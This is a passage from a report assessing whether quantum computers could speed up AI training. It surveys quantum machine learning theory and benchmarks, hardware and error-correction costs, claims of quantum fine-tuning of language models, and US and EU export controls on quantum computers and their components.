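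Cerezo and colleagues present this as a pattern in the cases they studied, without a general proof, and list several exceptions. They built a circuit that has no plateau and that a classical computer cannot simulate if certain cryptography is secure, though they call it contrived. A clever choice of starting angles might find a useful slope, though nobody has proved that one exists. Quantum Boltzmann machines use a different kind of error measure, so the argument does not directly apply to them. A simulation that is efficient in theory can still need too much computing power in practice, which leaves room for more modest quantum speed-ups.

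Later work has kept to this pattern. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) shows that avoiding a plateau does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate. However, classical computers can simulate all of the paper's plateau-free examples, and it claims no quantum advantage.

*Stacking the Deck* (Khatri, Zohren and Matos, 2026) proposes a circuit that can be adjusted to trade ease of training against difficulty of classical simulation. Each of its l layers combines k simpler circuits, and the computation required by the best known classical simulation grows as k^(2l). However, the guaranteed minimum variance of the error shrinks as 1/k^(3l). If the true variance is close to that minimum, the number of measurements needed to detect a slope in the error grows faster than the computation needed to simulate the circuit, and training on the quantum computer would be slower.

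### A proposal for training large models

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a fault-tolerant quantum computer to help train ordinary neural networks. A developer first trains a network on conventional chips, then prunes it by setting all but the largest weights to zero. The quantum computer takes in the remaining weights, carries out many training steps and returns the updated weights.

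HHL solves linear equations, but a training step usually depends on products and powers of the weights. Liu and colleagues treat each product as a new variable. If the update for a weight u contains u², they add u² to the list of unknowns, then u³, and so on, stopping at some point. All the training steps then form one very large linear system, which a version of HHL can solve. For n weights and T steps, the number of operations grows with T or T², multiplied by a power of log n. Ordinary training takes at least n × T operations.

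The cut-off does little harm if training is "dissipative" (small errors shrink from one step to the next). Liu and colleagues tested this on conventional computers with image-recognition networks. In a network of 7 million parameters, cut to the largest 10%, the estimated error shrank at first but later grew exponentially. They therefore suggest reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps, although the network loses some accuracy each time. For a network of 103 million parameters, they checked only the conditions at the start, which looked similar.

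The proposal depends on sparsity even more than on dissipation. A tenth of a trillion weights is still 100 billion, and loading that many takes at least 100 billion steps, however fast the solver is. For the number of steps to stay logarithmic, the number of remaining weights must hardly grow as models get larger. Liu and colleagues also assume that someone can write out the training equations, which they concede may not be possible for complicated networks. They claim to beat only the known classical ways of carrying out the same training steps.

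Even if all this works, pretraining, the most expensive part of training, would still run on conventional computers. Liu and colleagues leave it there because it depends on so much data that they find it harder to see how a quantum computer could help.

### What the benchmarks found

Because theory leaves many questions open, researchers have also tested quantum models against classical ones. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) found 55 papers from before 2024 that discussed quantum machine learning and one method outperforming another. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had outperformed a classical one, and only three reported the opposite.

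Bowles and colleagues suspected that selective publication makes quantum models look better than they are. In their hypothetical example, 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best result. Even if quantum models averaged 0.55 on a test and classical models averaged 0.65, the published quantum results would average 0.74.

They then ran their own comparison of 12 well-known quantum models with standard classical models on 160 small datasets. The classical models did better overall. The team also removed entanglement from the quantum models, which makes them easy to simulate on a classical computer. Most did as well as before or better, so their performance did not depend on having a quantum computer.

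Newer comparisons have produced similar results. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, compared seven quantum models with classical counterparts and found that the quantum models were no better in overall accuracy or training time. *Matched but Not Better* (2026), a benchmark on six clinical datasets, cites a study that found no significant quantum advantage in any of 29 comparisons. *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (2026) tested models that detect network intrusions. Classical models matched or beat the quantum ones on overall detection, but on one dataset, with false alarms limited to 1%, a four-qubit hybrid caught more attacks than the best classical model.

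These tests provide little evidence about large quantum computers. Bowles and colleagues simulated their circuits on ordinary computers and could go no higher than 18 qubits, and a classical computer can do anything a quantum model of that size can.

### Stronger results since 2025

In *Mind the gaps*, Eisert and Preskill (2025) set three conditions for a worthwhile quantum application: a quantum computer can run it efficiently, any classical method would take much longer, and someone cares about the answer. Two recent results from teams that include Google researchers come closer to meeting these conditions than the earlier trainable circuits did.

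In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) built a model that a classical computer can train but only a quantum computer can run at full size. The model takes in a string of bits and outputs another, drawn at random from a distribution it has learned. Its circuits are hardest to simulate when the input is all zeros and become easier as the input contains more ones. The training examples include many of the easier inputs, and a classical computer can work out the circuit's settings from their outputs. The quantum computer then uses those settings to produce outputs for the hardest input.

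The team tested this on a Google processor with 68 qubits. At larger sizes, the quantum model matched the target distribution considerably better than transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and decision trees trained on the same data. A specialised simulator might have been able to simulate circuits of that size. The team also showed that an earlier Google experiment, which is beyond classical simulation, corresponds to a larger version of the model. They used that experiment's results to estimate how well the larger version would perform. About a million training samples would be enough to learn it.

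This avoids barren plateaus by training classically and then sampling on a quantum computer, an approach that Cerezo and colleagues had left open. It does not meet Eisert and Preskill's third condition, because the training data came from a quantum circuit of the same design as the model. Huang and colleagues leave the search for practical data with suitable patterns to future work.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a small quantum computer can classify ordinary data, or find its main patterns, with exponentially less memory than any classical computer needs. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, deals with the loading problem by never storing the dataset. It uses each example to slightly rotate one part of the quantum state, then discards the example.

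Suppose the data is a table of a million cells, each holding 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs a state in which every cell with a 1 has its sign flipped. The computer receives 100 million random samples, so each cell comes up about 100 times. Whenever a sample shows a 1, the computer rotates that cell's amplitude by a hundredth of a half-turn. By the end, the amplitude of each cell with a 1 has rotated by about a half-turn, which flips its sign. The remaining error is on the order of the number of cells divided by the number of samples, here about 1%.

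A quantum algorithm that reads the table Q times needs a new sketch for each reading, and each sketch must be more accurate as Q grows, so the number of samples grows with Q². A classical computer that receives the same samples must keep information from earlier batches in memory. Zhao and colleagues show that it needs memory of at least about C ÷ Q², where C is the number of readings a classical algorithm would require. For some problems, Q stays constant while C grows almost as fast as the table, so the classical computer's memory must grow almost as fast too.

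Their algorithm also deals with readout by using repeated measurements to build a compact classical model, which can label new cases without the quantum computer. For film reviews and gene activity in single cells, they estimate that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. The estimates come from the method's mathematical guarantees because nobody can simulate such long circuits on 60 qubits. The comparison used general-purpose classical methods.

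The quantum advantage is mainly in memory. Loading the data still takes time roughly proportional to the size of the dataset, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory to store the data has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. They also prove that a quantum computer needs less time and fewer samples when the data keeps changing, but only compared with classical computers with limited memory.

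AI developers are rarely that short of memory. At four bytes each, the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a frontier run would take up about 68 terabytes, which a few ordinary servers can hold. The proofs also concern simple linear methods, and nobody has extended them to training a deep network.

Markidis tried a version of the method on a small problem, matching DNA sequences by the short fragments they contain. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were too deep for current quantum computers. To keep the memory advantage, the machine would also have to accept live data in the middle of a calculation without losing its quantum state, and today's platforms mostly run circuits submitted in advance. The theory is developing faster than the hardware. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) adapts the same accumulation of small rotations to data in which each item appears a fixed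 number of times in random order.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

All the large speed-ups in this section rely on some pattern in the problem. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved that, for one broad class of questions, large speed-ups require such a pattern. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in the late 2000s.

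PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains its result in terms of "looks" at a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions in superposition. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about the string after T looks. According to the theorem, an ordinary computer can closely estimate the algorithm's probability of answering yes for all but a small fraction of strings, using a number of looks that grows only as a fixed power of T. This rules out an exponential saving in looks for random strings.

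The ordinary computer can do this because the probability of a yes is a polynomial in the bits, with at most 2T bits multiplied together in any term. PSI proved that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit substantially influences its value. The computer reads that bit, works out the polynomial that remains, and repeats this until the unread bits hardly affect the result.

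Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, argues that the theorem excludes only a kind of speed-up that most experts already doubted, although some commentators took it to mean the end of quantum advantage. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, because its data repeats, or the simulation of molecules and materials, which generally does not work by reading a string. Yamakawa and Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential savings are possible even on random data when the task is to find something rather than answer yes or no. The theorem also allows savings smaller than exponential. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, notes that it applies to how often a computer must read the data, not to the total time it needs.

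It also does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose hardest cases contain a hidden correlation that the quantum algorithm detects. The restriction is mild for machine learning in general, because random data contains nothing to learn. Text and images are full of patterns, but nobody has shown that these patterns would let a quantum computer train a language model in far fewer steps.

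## Today's quantum computers measured against a frontier training run

Even if someone found a quantum algorithm that trained language models in far fewer steps, they would still need a machine that could run it. The largest experiments with logical qubits in 2026 ran a few thousand operations, whereas the example frontier run takes 10^26 operations.

### The machines in late 2026

Most leading machines use one of two kinds of qubit. Google, IBM and several Chinese groups build superconducting circuits, which work near absolute zero and complete a gate on two qubits in tens of nanoseconds. Quantinuum, a US-British company, and IonQ, an American one, hold charged atoms (ions) in electric fields. Ions make fewer errors but are much slower. *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (Knitter, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of roughly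 0.9 milliseconds for a two-qubit gate on IonQ's Forte Enterprise, or about 1,100 gates a second if they run one after another.

Engineers usually compare machines by the error rate of their two-qubit gates, which cause most of the errors. These are the makers' own figures:

| Machine | Maker | Type | Physical qubits | Error per two-qubit gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow (2024) | Google, US | Superconducting | 105 | about 0.33% |
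| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (2025) | University of Science and Technology of China | Superconducting | 105 | about 0.38% |
| Helios (2025) | Quantinuum, US and UK | Trapped ions | 98 | about 0.08% |

Google was still announcing results from Willow in November 2026. IBM's Nighthawk had 120 qubits when it came out in 2025. *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026) mentions a newer generation released in September 2026. The Finnish company IQM offers a 54-qubit machine, and China's Origin Wukong has 72 qubits.

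At Willow's error rate, a calculation with 1,000 two-qubit gates finishes without an error about 4% of the time. At Helios's error rate, the figure is about 45%, but it falls to about 0.03% with 10,000 gates. Long calculations therefore need error correction.

### What one logical qubit costs

The most studied error-correction method is the surface code, which spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of physical ones. Half of the physical qubits hold the data, and the other half repeatedly check whether neighbouring data qubits still agree, which reveals errors without revealing the stored information. A grid with d data qubits along each side has "distance" d, takes about 2d² physical qubits, and can correct any (d − 1) ÷ 2 errors at a time.

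Google's 2024 experiment on Willow stored one logical qubit at distance 7, using 101 physical qubits. The logical qubit failed in about 0.14% of correction cycles, each of which took about a microsecond. Every time the team increased the distance by two, the failure rate fell by a factor of 2.14. If that trend continued, a failure rate of one in a million would take distance 27 and about 1,450 physical qubits, and one in a trillion would take distance 63 and about 7,900.

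A logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits when their error rate is lower. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, assume an error rate of 0.1% per gate and choose a code distance of 31, which takes 2 × 31², or about 1,900, physical qubits for each logical one.

A useful machine must compute as well as store data. The surface code protects some gates with little overhead, but others, including those needed for multiplication, use up a specially prepared "magic state" each time. In the design Hoefler and colleagues use, one factory for these states takes up 147,904 physical qubits, as much space as 77 logical qubits.

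Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026), in *Bringing the magic*, announced that "magic state cultivation", a way to prepare magic states with fewer resources, works on Google's hardware. According to EconoTimes' *Google says quantum technique cuts errors roughly 40-fold on Willow* (2026), preparing these states might have used up to 95% of a quantum computer's resources.

Companies often advertise their number of logical qubits, but the term covers very different levels of protection. The American company Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the code has distance 2, so it can detect an error but not correct it. The usual response to a detected error is to discard the run and start again, which becomes unworkable in long calculations because almost every run contains an error.

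The largest trial that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran on an optimisation problem used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, with 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) adds that the researchers did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation.

In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 "T gates", which usually need magic states, on 70 logical qubits. The logical error rate was a tenth of the physical one. The experiment took about 15 minutes and produced samples that leading classical methods could not practically reproduce. However, the task's only use was to test the computer.

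Trapped-ion computers may need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the trapped-ion computer Helios reached a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Even if every logical operation were that reliable, a calculation with 100 million of them would have about 500 failures.

In its 2025 roadmap, IBM promises a machine called Starling for 2029 that would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. The next machine, planned for 2033 or later, would run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits. Quantinuum also aims to build a fault-tolerant computer around the end of the decade.

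IBM's nearer-term plans concern physical qubits. IBM (2026) says its next Nighthawk processor will run 10,000 operations accurately. *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the processor will have 520 qubits and that IBM plans to link two of these processors in 2027. Holwerda quotes a report that IBM had previously intended to link nine smaller processors, so IBM has changed how it plans to reach the same total number of qubits.

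### Running the training arithmetic directly

Suppose a future quantum computer performs a million logical gates a second, ten times the speed Hoefler and colleagues assume for each qubit. If each gate did the work of one FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10^20 seconds, or about 3 trillion years. With 10,000 qubits working at that speed in parallel, the run would still take about 300 million years.

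But one gate does much less than one FLOP. Hoefler and colleagues calculate how fast a hypothetical machine with 10,000 logical qubits, which would need about 19 million physical ones, could multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. They count only the multiplication of the numbers' 10-bit main parts and ignore additions. Each multiplication uses 2 × 10² = 200 magic states, one after another, which takes 2 milliseconds at 10 microseconds per gate. A multiplier and the factories that supply it occupy about 474 logical qubits, so the machine has room for 21 multipliers and performs about 10,500 multiplications a second.

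NVIDIA's A100 performs about 195 trillion multiplications a second by the same paper's count, nearly 19 billion times as many as the quantum computer. About half of the operations in a training run are multiplications, so the quantum computer would need around 150 trillion years to complete the example run.

A quadratic speed-up, like that of Grover's search algorithm, would cut the number of steps to its square root, here 10^13. At a million steps a second, that takes 116 days, about as long as a real training run. But if each step needs 1,000 gates and the machine runs a million gates a second, the time rises to more than 300 years. Even 1,000 gates are enough for only five of the multiplications above, and the example model needs a trillion multiplications to process a single token.

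The calculation also assumes a speed-up that nobody has found for training. Training is a long chain of updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, rather than a search.

### How large a speed-up would have to be

For problems that do allow a quantum speed-up, Hoefler and colleagues calculate when the quantum computer would overtake a classical one. They suppose that both computers repeatedly evaluate the same function, such as a test of whether a candidate solution works. With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer needs N evaluations and the classical one needs N². If one operation takes the quantum computer t_q seconds and the classical computer t_c, the two finish together when

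N = t_q ÷ t_c

They compare the quantum computer with a single special-purpose chip that could perform 550 trillion multiplications a second. N is then about 52 billion. They also require the quantum computer to finish within a million seconds, or roughly two weeks, which is enough time for only about 10.5 billion multiplications. That leaves 0.2 multiplications for each of the N evaluations, so even a function with a single multiplication would take too long.

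Larger speed-ups leave much more room:

| Speed-up | Evaluations on a classical computer | Multiplications allowed per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | N² | 0.2 |
| Cubic | N³ | 45,800 |
| Quartic | N⁴ | 2.8 million |

Hoefler and colleagues conclude that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speed-up, and preferably an exponential one. They expect many machine learning proposals, among other applications, to fail with current algorithms, and are most hopeful about chemistry and materials science. Even with a quartic speed-up, the number of operations allowed is about a thousandth of what a language model with 3 billion parameters needs to process one token.

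Hoefler and colleagues expect these conclusions to hold even if quantum hardware improves greatly. If the quantum computer became 100 times faster, the quadratic allowance would rise 10,000-fold, to about 2,000 multiplications, because the faster machine would overtake the classical one after fewer evaluations and complete more operations in two weeks. That could be enough for some simple search problems, but they compare the quantum computer with only one classical chip. Against the 29,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier run, the allowance would fall below 0.1 multiplications.

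An earlier paper, *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), reached a similar result by considering parallel computing. It found a case in which a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up would overtake a single processor in 2.4 hours but would need about a year to overtake 3,000 processors.

Loading data is a separate obstacle. If loading each bit takes one gate, a quantum computer with 10,000 qubits and 10-microsecond gates can take in a billion bits a second. A GPU can read from its memory 10,000 times as fast. Hoefler and colleagues therefore recommend quantum computers for problems that need a lot of computation on little data.

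The limit affects the weights more than the training text. The 68 terabytes of text in the earlier example would take about six days to load once. But 10,000 logical qubits cannot hold a trillion weights as ordinary numbers, so the weights would have to be reloaded after each update. Loading a trillion 16-bit weights takes about four and a half hours. If the developer updated them after every ten million tokens, the run would have 1.7 million updates, and the reloading would take about 860 years in total. A method that kept the weights in a quantum state could avoid this, but it would face the loading and readout problems described in the previous section.

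Later estimates are more favourable to quantum computers for particular problems. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) studies 8-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions, each involving eight variables. With 179 variables, a quantum computer could overtake the best classical solvers within a few hours, even if those solvers run in parallel. With 233, it would finish in 82 hours and be 100 times as fast. The first case needs about 74 million physical qubits, hundreds of thousands of times as many as Willow has. 8-SAT problems also suit quantum computers unusually well, because their descriptions are short and solving them consists of searching.

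Other recent work supports the older conclusion. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) examines a pure search problem and finds that ordinary hardware is still faster and cheaper. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), a survey of larger speed-ups, warns that they may bring no practical gain once the overhead of input, output and error correction is included.

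### Language models fine-tuned with quantum circuits

Several companies have nevertheless reported improving language models with quantum processors. All of them started with a model already trained on conventional chips.

The best-known report came from China in April 2025. Global Times' *China’s homegrown superconducting quantum computer completes world’s first fine-tuning* (2025) said that scientists had fine-tuned a model with billions of parameters on Origin Wukong, and that its accuracy in mathematics had risen from 68% to 82%. Chen Zhaoyun, one of the researchers, called the work the first practical use of a real quantum computer for fine-tuning a large language model, according to the South China Morning Post.

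The team's own paper, *Quantum-Enhanced LLM Efficient Fine Tuning* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes a smaller role for the quantum chip. The team trained its additions to two 7-billion-parameter models by simulating the quantum circuits in software, and used Wukong only for inference.

The method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable modules to some layers. Each module compresses its input into a few numbers, one per qubit, which set the angles of the circuit's first gates. The module then mixes the circuit's measured output with that of a small ordinary network. Kong and colleagues compared this method with LoRA, a standard method that adds small tables of trainable weights, and with QuanTA, which uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on ordinary hardware.

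On a set of counselling dialogues, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better:

| Method | Where the added part ran | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Conventional hardware | 5.579 |
| QuanTA | Conventional hardware | 5.076 |
| New method | Simulated quantum circuit | 4.835 |
| New method | Wukong | 4.833 |

The simulation achieved more than 99% of the improvement over LoRA without the chip. The new method also used 0.3 million trainable parameters, compared with LoRA's 1.26 million, but that reduction does not depend on the chip either. Kong and colleagues do not report results for a version without the quantum circuit, so some of the improvement may come from the module's non-quantum parts.

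Wukong's results look more impressive in mathematics, where it answered 100% of the questions correctly under strict marking, compared with 93% for the simulation and 83% for LoRA. But the test sets had only 30 to 100 examples. With 30 questions, the gap between Wukong and the simulation would be two answers. Kong and colleagues suggest that noise in the chip may help the model reason, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

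IonQ's result in *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Mei and colleagues, 2025) came entirely from simulations on GPUs, not from a quantum chip. The researchers started with a model of about 110 million parameters, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, and added a small quantum circuit to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They kept the original model's weights fixed and trained and validated the circuit on 512 reviews.

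The best quantum version used 14 simulated qubits and classified 92.7% of the test reviews correctly. IonQ's headline gain of 3.14 percentage points is measured against a simple classifier with a similar number of parameters, which scored 89.56%. An ordinary neural network in place of the circuit scored 91.44%, though it had 148,000 parameters and the quantum version had fewer than 900. Fine-tuning the whole model in the usual way scored 93.62%, better than any quantum version.

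Knitter and colleagues, most of them also at IonQ, followed this with a test on the 36-qubit Forte Enterprise. They again trained in simulation, then used the chip to classify 250 reviews with circuits of up to 18 qubits and 63 two-qubit gates. The chip's best score was 91.2%, compared with 89.56% for the same simple classifier. The difference is about four reviews in 250, which is smaller than the standard error of 1.8 points. The team tuned a noise filter on the same reviews, so it describes 91.2% as an upper bound. Without the filter, the score was 90.8%.

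A perfect simulation of the 18-qubit circuit scored 92.06%, so running it on real hardware made the classifier slightly worse. The simulation tracks 262,144 numbers, which a laptop can do easily. Knitter and colleagues acknowledge that classical computers can simulate their circuits efficiently.

The quantum chip was also slow. The team ran the 18-qubit circuit 20,000 times for each review to average out the noise. At 0.9 milliseconds per gate, the two-qubit gates alone would take about 19 minutes per review.

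The paper's main claim is an estimate, extrapolated from its measurements, that the quantum computer would use less energy than a GPU for circuits of more than about 34 qubits. But the GPU in that comparison is simulating the full quantum circuit, and the computation this requires doubles with every added qubit. A company that wants to classify reviews has no reason to simulate a quantum circuit. Logistic regression, one of the paper's baselines, scored 89.06% with 769 parameters and needs fewer than a thousand multiplications per review.

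Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, put quantum circuits inside a language model instead of adding them at the end. In *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers*, Aizpurua, Lorén and colleagues (2024) replaced one table of 110,592 weights in a small model with two circuits, of ten and eight qubits, and a classical part with 36 parameters. Perplexity rose by less than 0.3%. When the team added and trained another component, perplexity fell to as much as 1.6% below the original model's. They also ran part of the circuits on a superconducting processor.

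The count of 36 parameters excludes the circuits, which now hold most of the table's information. One circuit in the 36-parameter version is a single general gate on ten qubits. Such a gate has more than 500,000 independent numbers when written as an ordinary table, several times as many as the weights it helped to replace. The component behind the 1.6% gain is also an ordinary table of numbers that a GPU can multiply directly.

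## Export controls on quantum computers

Although no quantum computer can yet help train a frontier model, the United States controls the most advanced ones more widely than it controls neuromorphic chips. Exporters need a licence to send a quantum computer above certain limits to any country, unless an exception applies. These controls date from September 2024 and also cover the refrigerators, electronics and purified materials needed to build the machines.

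### The sliding scale

ECCN 4A906 rates a quantum computer by two numbers. One is its count of physical qubits, and the other is the average error of its controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gates, which flip one qubit only if a neighbouring qubit is in the state 1. The more qubits a machine has, the more errors it can make and still fall under the control:

| Physical qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error is |
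|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | at any level |

The Bureau of Industry and Security published these limits in 2024. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an online copy of the entry in the federal regulations, has the same figures. Only working qubits count, meaning those that the operator can set, run gates on and read out.

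Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits, which puts it in the first row. The entry does not cover it because its error rate of about 0.08% is above that row's limit of 0.01%. With two more qubits of the same quality, it would move to the second row and be covered, because its error rate would be below that row's limit of 0.1%. Quantinuum could stay outside the entry by building a machine with 99 qubits. Switching off a few qubits of a larger machine in software might not be enough, because the definition refers to the qubits the computer is capable of controlling.

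Google's Willow has 105 qubits, but its error rate is more than three times the limit in the second row, so the control does not cover it either. The control will probably cover IBM's planned 520-qubit Nighthawk. The limit for a machine of that size is 0.4%, and at that rate the 10,000 operations IBM wants it to run accurately would produce about 40 errors, so IBM needs an error rate well below the limit to meet its own target.

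The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the scale slides because a large machine can tolerate more error-prone qubits, as it has enough of them to detect and correct mistakes. Without correction, the large machines in the table would be nearly useless. Suppose all the qubits work in pairs, so that one layer of gates on 34 qubits has 17 gates. At an error rate of 0.01% per gate, that machine makes about one error every 600 layers, while a machine with 1,100 qubits and an error rate of 0.6% makes about three errors in every layer.

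The entry already covers any quantum computer that might matter for training AI, except quantum annealers. The United States would control the export of Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical machine, which has 19 million physical qubits, at any error rate and without a rule about AI. Quantum annealers settle gradually into a good solution to an optimisation problem instead of running a series of gates. D-Wave, which sells annealers, has machines with more than 4,000 qubits.

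### Why 34 qubits?

Several governments adopted the figure of 34 before the United States did, and at first they all refused to disclose the scientific reasons for it. *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers*, a Slashdot post by MattSparkes that summarises a *New Scientist* report, describes identical controls that came out of secret international talks. The post calls the bans "seemingly pointless" because even the most advanced machines known at the time were too small and made too many errors to break encryption.

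A stronger version of this objection is that an ordinary computer can do anything a 34-qubit machine can. Describing 34 entangled qubits takes 2^34, or about 17 billion, complex numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. To simulate a gate, the server has to read all of these numbers and write them back, which takes about half a second if it can move a terabyte a second. A quantum computer at the 0.01% limit makes an error about once in 10,000 gates, and the server could simulate that many gates without errors in about an hour and a half.

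When the Bureau of Industry and Security published the American rule, it presented the limits as a measure of engineering progress and didn't claim that a 34-qubit machine can compute anything dangerous. In its view, a small machine with extremely good qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits. A buyer could take the small machine apart and learn how its maker achieved such low error rates, which nobody can learn from a simulation.

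This is a reasonable defence of the first row, and the error limit makes that row much narrower than the headlines about "34 qubits" suggested. Helios's error rate is eight times the row's limit. The objection also weakens quickly as machines grow, since storing the state of 50 qubits would take 18 million gigabytes. But the Bureau still has not explained why the scale starts at 34 rather than 30 or 40. It says only that a "near-term generation" of machines will reach that number at the specified error rates, and that this represents a high level of sophistication.

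### Refrigerators, control chips and silicon

A country that cannot buy a quantum computer may try to build one, so the rule also covers parts and materials. Chips that hold qubits, and the devices that control and measure them, fall under 4A906 itself if their makers specially designed them for a computer in the table. Other entries apply whatever machine the buyer has in mind:

| Entry | What it covers | Why a builder needs it |
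|---|---|---|
| 3A901.a | Control chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below | Fewer cables between the qubits and their controls |
| 3A901.b | Certain very low-noise signal amplifiers | Reading the faint signals from qubits |
| 3A904 | Powerful cryogenic refrigerators and some of their parts | Cooling large numbers of qubits |
| 3B904 | Equipment for testing wafers of chips at very low temperatures | Faster development of new qubits |
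| 3C907 to 3C909 | Silicon and germanium enriched in certain isotopes | Qubits made from the spin of particles |

The first of these entries concerns a wiring problem. Superconducting qubits typically work within 0.02 kelvin of absolute zero. Ordinary control chips stop working well before they get that cold, and they would also warm the qubits, so engineers keep them at a distance and run cables to the processor. With thousands of qubits, the cables take up too much room and slow the machine down. Control chips that work at very low temperatures could sit inside the refrigerator instead.

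The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. Removing even this little heat is very difficult at such low temperatures. Laboratories doing basic research tend to use weaker refrigerators, while developers of large quantum computers use the strongest. The Bureau acknowledges that this distinction is "not clear-cut", so some physicists who do not work on computing will also need licences.

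The silicon entries cover silicon purified to increase its share of silicon-28, which has a non-magnetic nucleus. Some other silicon atoms have magnetic nuclei, which disturb qubits stored in the spins of nearby electrons. Inspectors can't see the difference between purified and ordinary silicon, but sellers normally supply a certificate listing the isotopes in each batch, and the Bureau expects officials to rely on these certificates.

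### Licences and matching controls abroad

The Bureau treats applications differently depending on the destination. It presumes approval for countries in its Group A:1. Mondaq's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items* describes this group as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. The Bureau presumes denial for China, Russia and other countries that raise security concerns or face an arms embargo, and it decides the remaining applications case by case. Quantum computers have no exemption for low-value items, unlike neural computers, which have a $5,000 allowance.

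The exception for countries with equivalent controls, called Implemented Export Controls, applies item by item. If a country has equivalent controls on quantum computers but none on purified silicon, American companies can ship it the computers without a licence but not the silicon. The exception gives allies a reason to copy the American list, and it closes a route for buyers in China to order through a third country. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), names Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom among the countries that qualify.

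Governments would normally have agreed such a list in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia has vetoed updates since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains. Supporters of the quantum controls therefore passed them separately, including Spain in May 2023, France in February 2024 and Denmark in June 2024. Hogan Lovells also lists the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the countries with national lists of emerging technologies. SIPRI observes that the Arrangement was still a useful place to discuss quantum controls, though it never adopted them.

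National lists can differ in wording and coverage, which is awkward in a single market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (September 2025) replaced the list of controlled items for the whole EU. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the Commission published it on 14 November, after a two-month period for objections, and it took effect the next day. Items that Russia had blocked but EU governments supported now have numbers in a new "500 series". Quantum computers are listed as 4A506, compared with 4A906 on the American list.

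CMS's *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update* shows that the two lists agree closely on quantum hardware. The EU list also covers cryogenic electronics, signal amplifiers, cooling systems and wafer probers, and Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* mentions silicon and germanium materials as well. The British government scheduled a similar update for 16 December 2025. The Commission revised the EU list again in September 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips.

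### Foreign researchers

The usual deemed-export rules would have required a licence for each Chinese graduate student working on controlled quantum technology in the United States. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded by American universities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that a licence requirement would be "devastating" to progress in the field.

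It therefore exempted nationals of most countries. For people from China, Russia and the other countries for which it presumes denial, it issued a general licence, which gives permission in advance to everyone who meets its conditions. Employers do not need to apply for this licence but must report what they shared and with whom. People on the government's lists of restricted parties do not qualify. The rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

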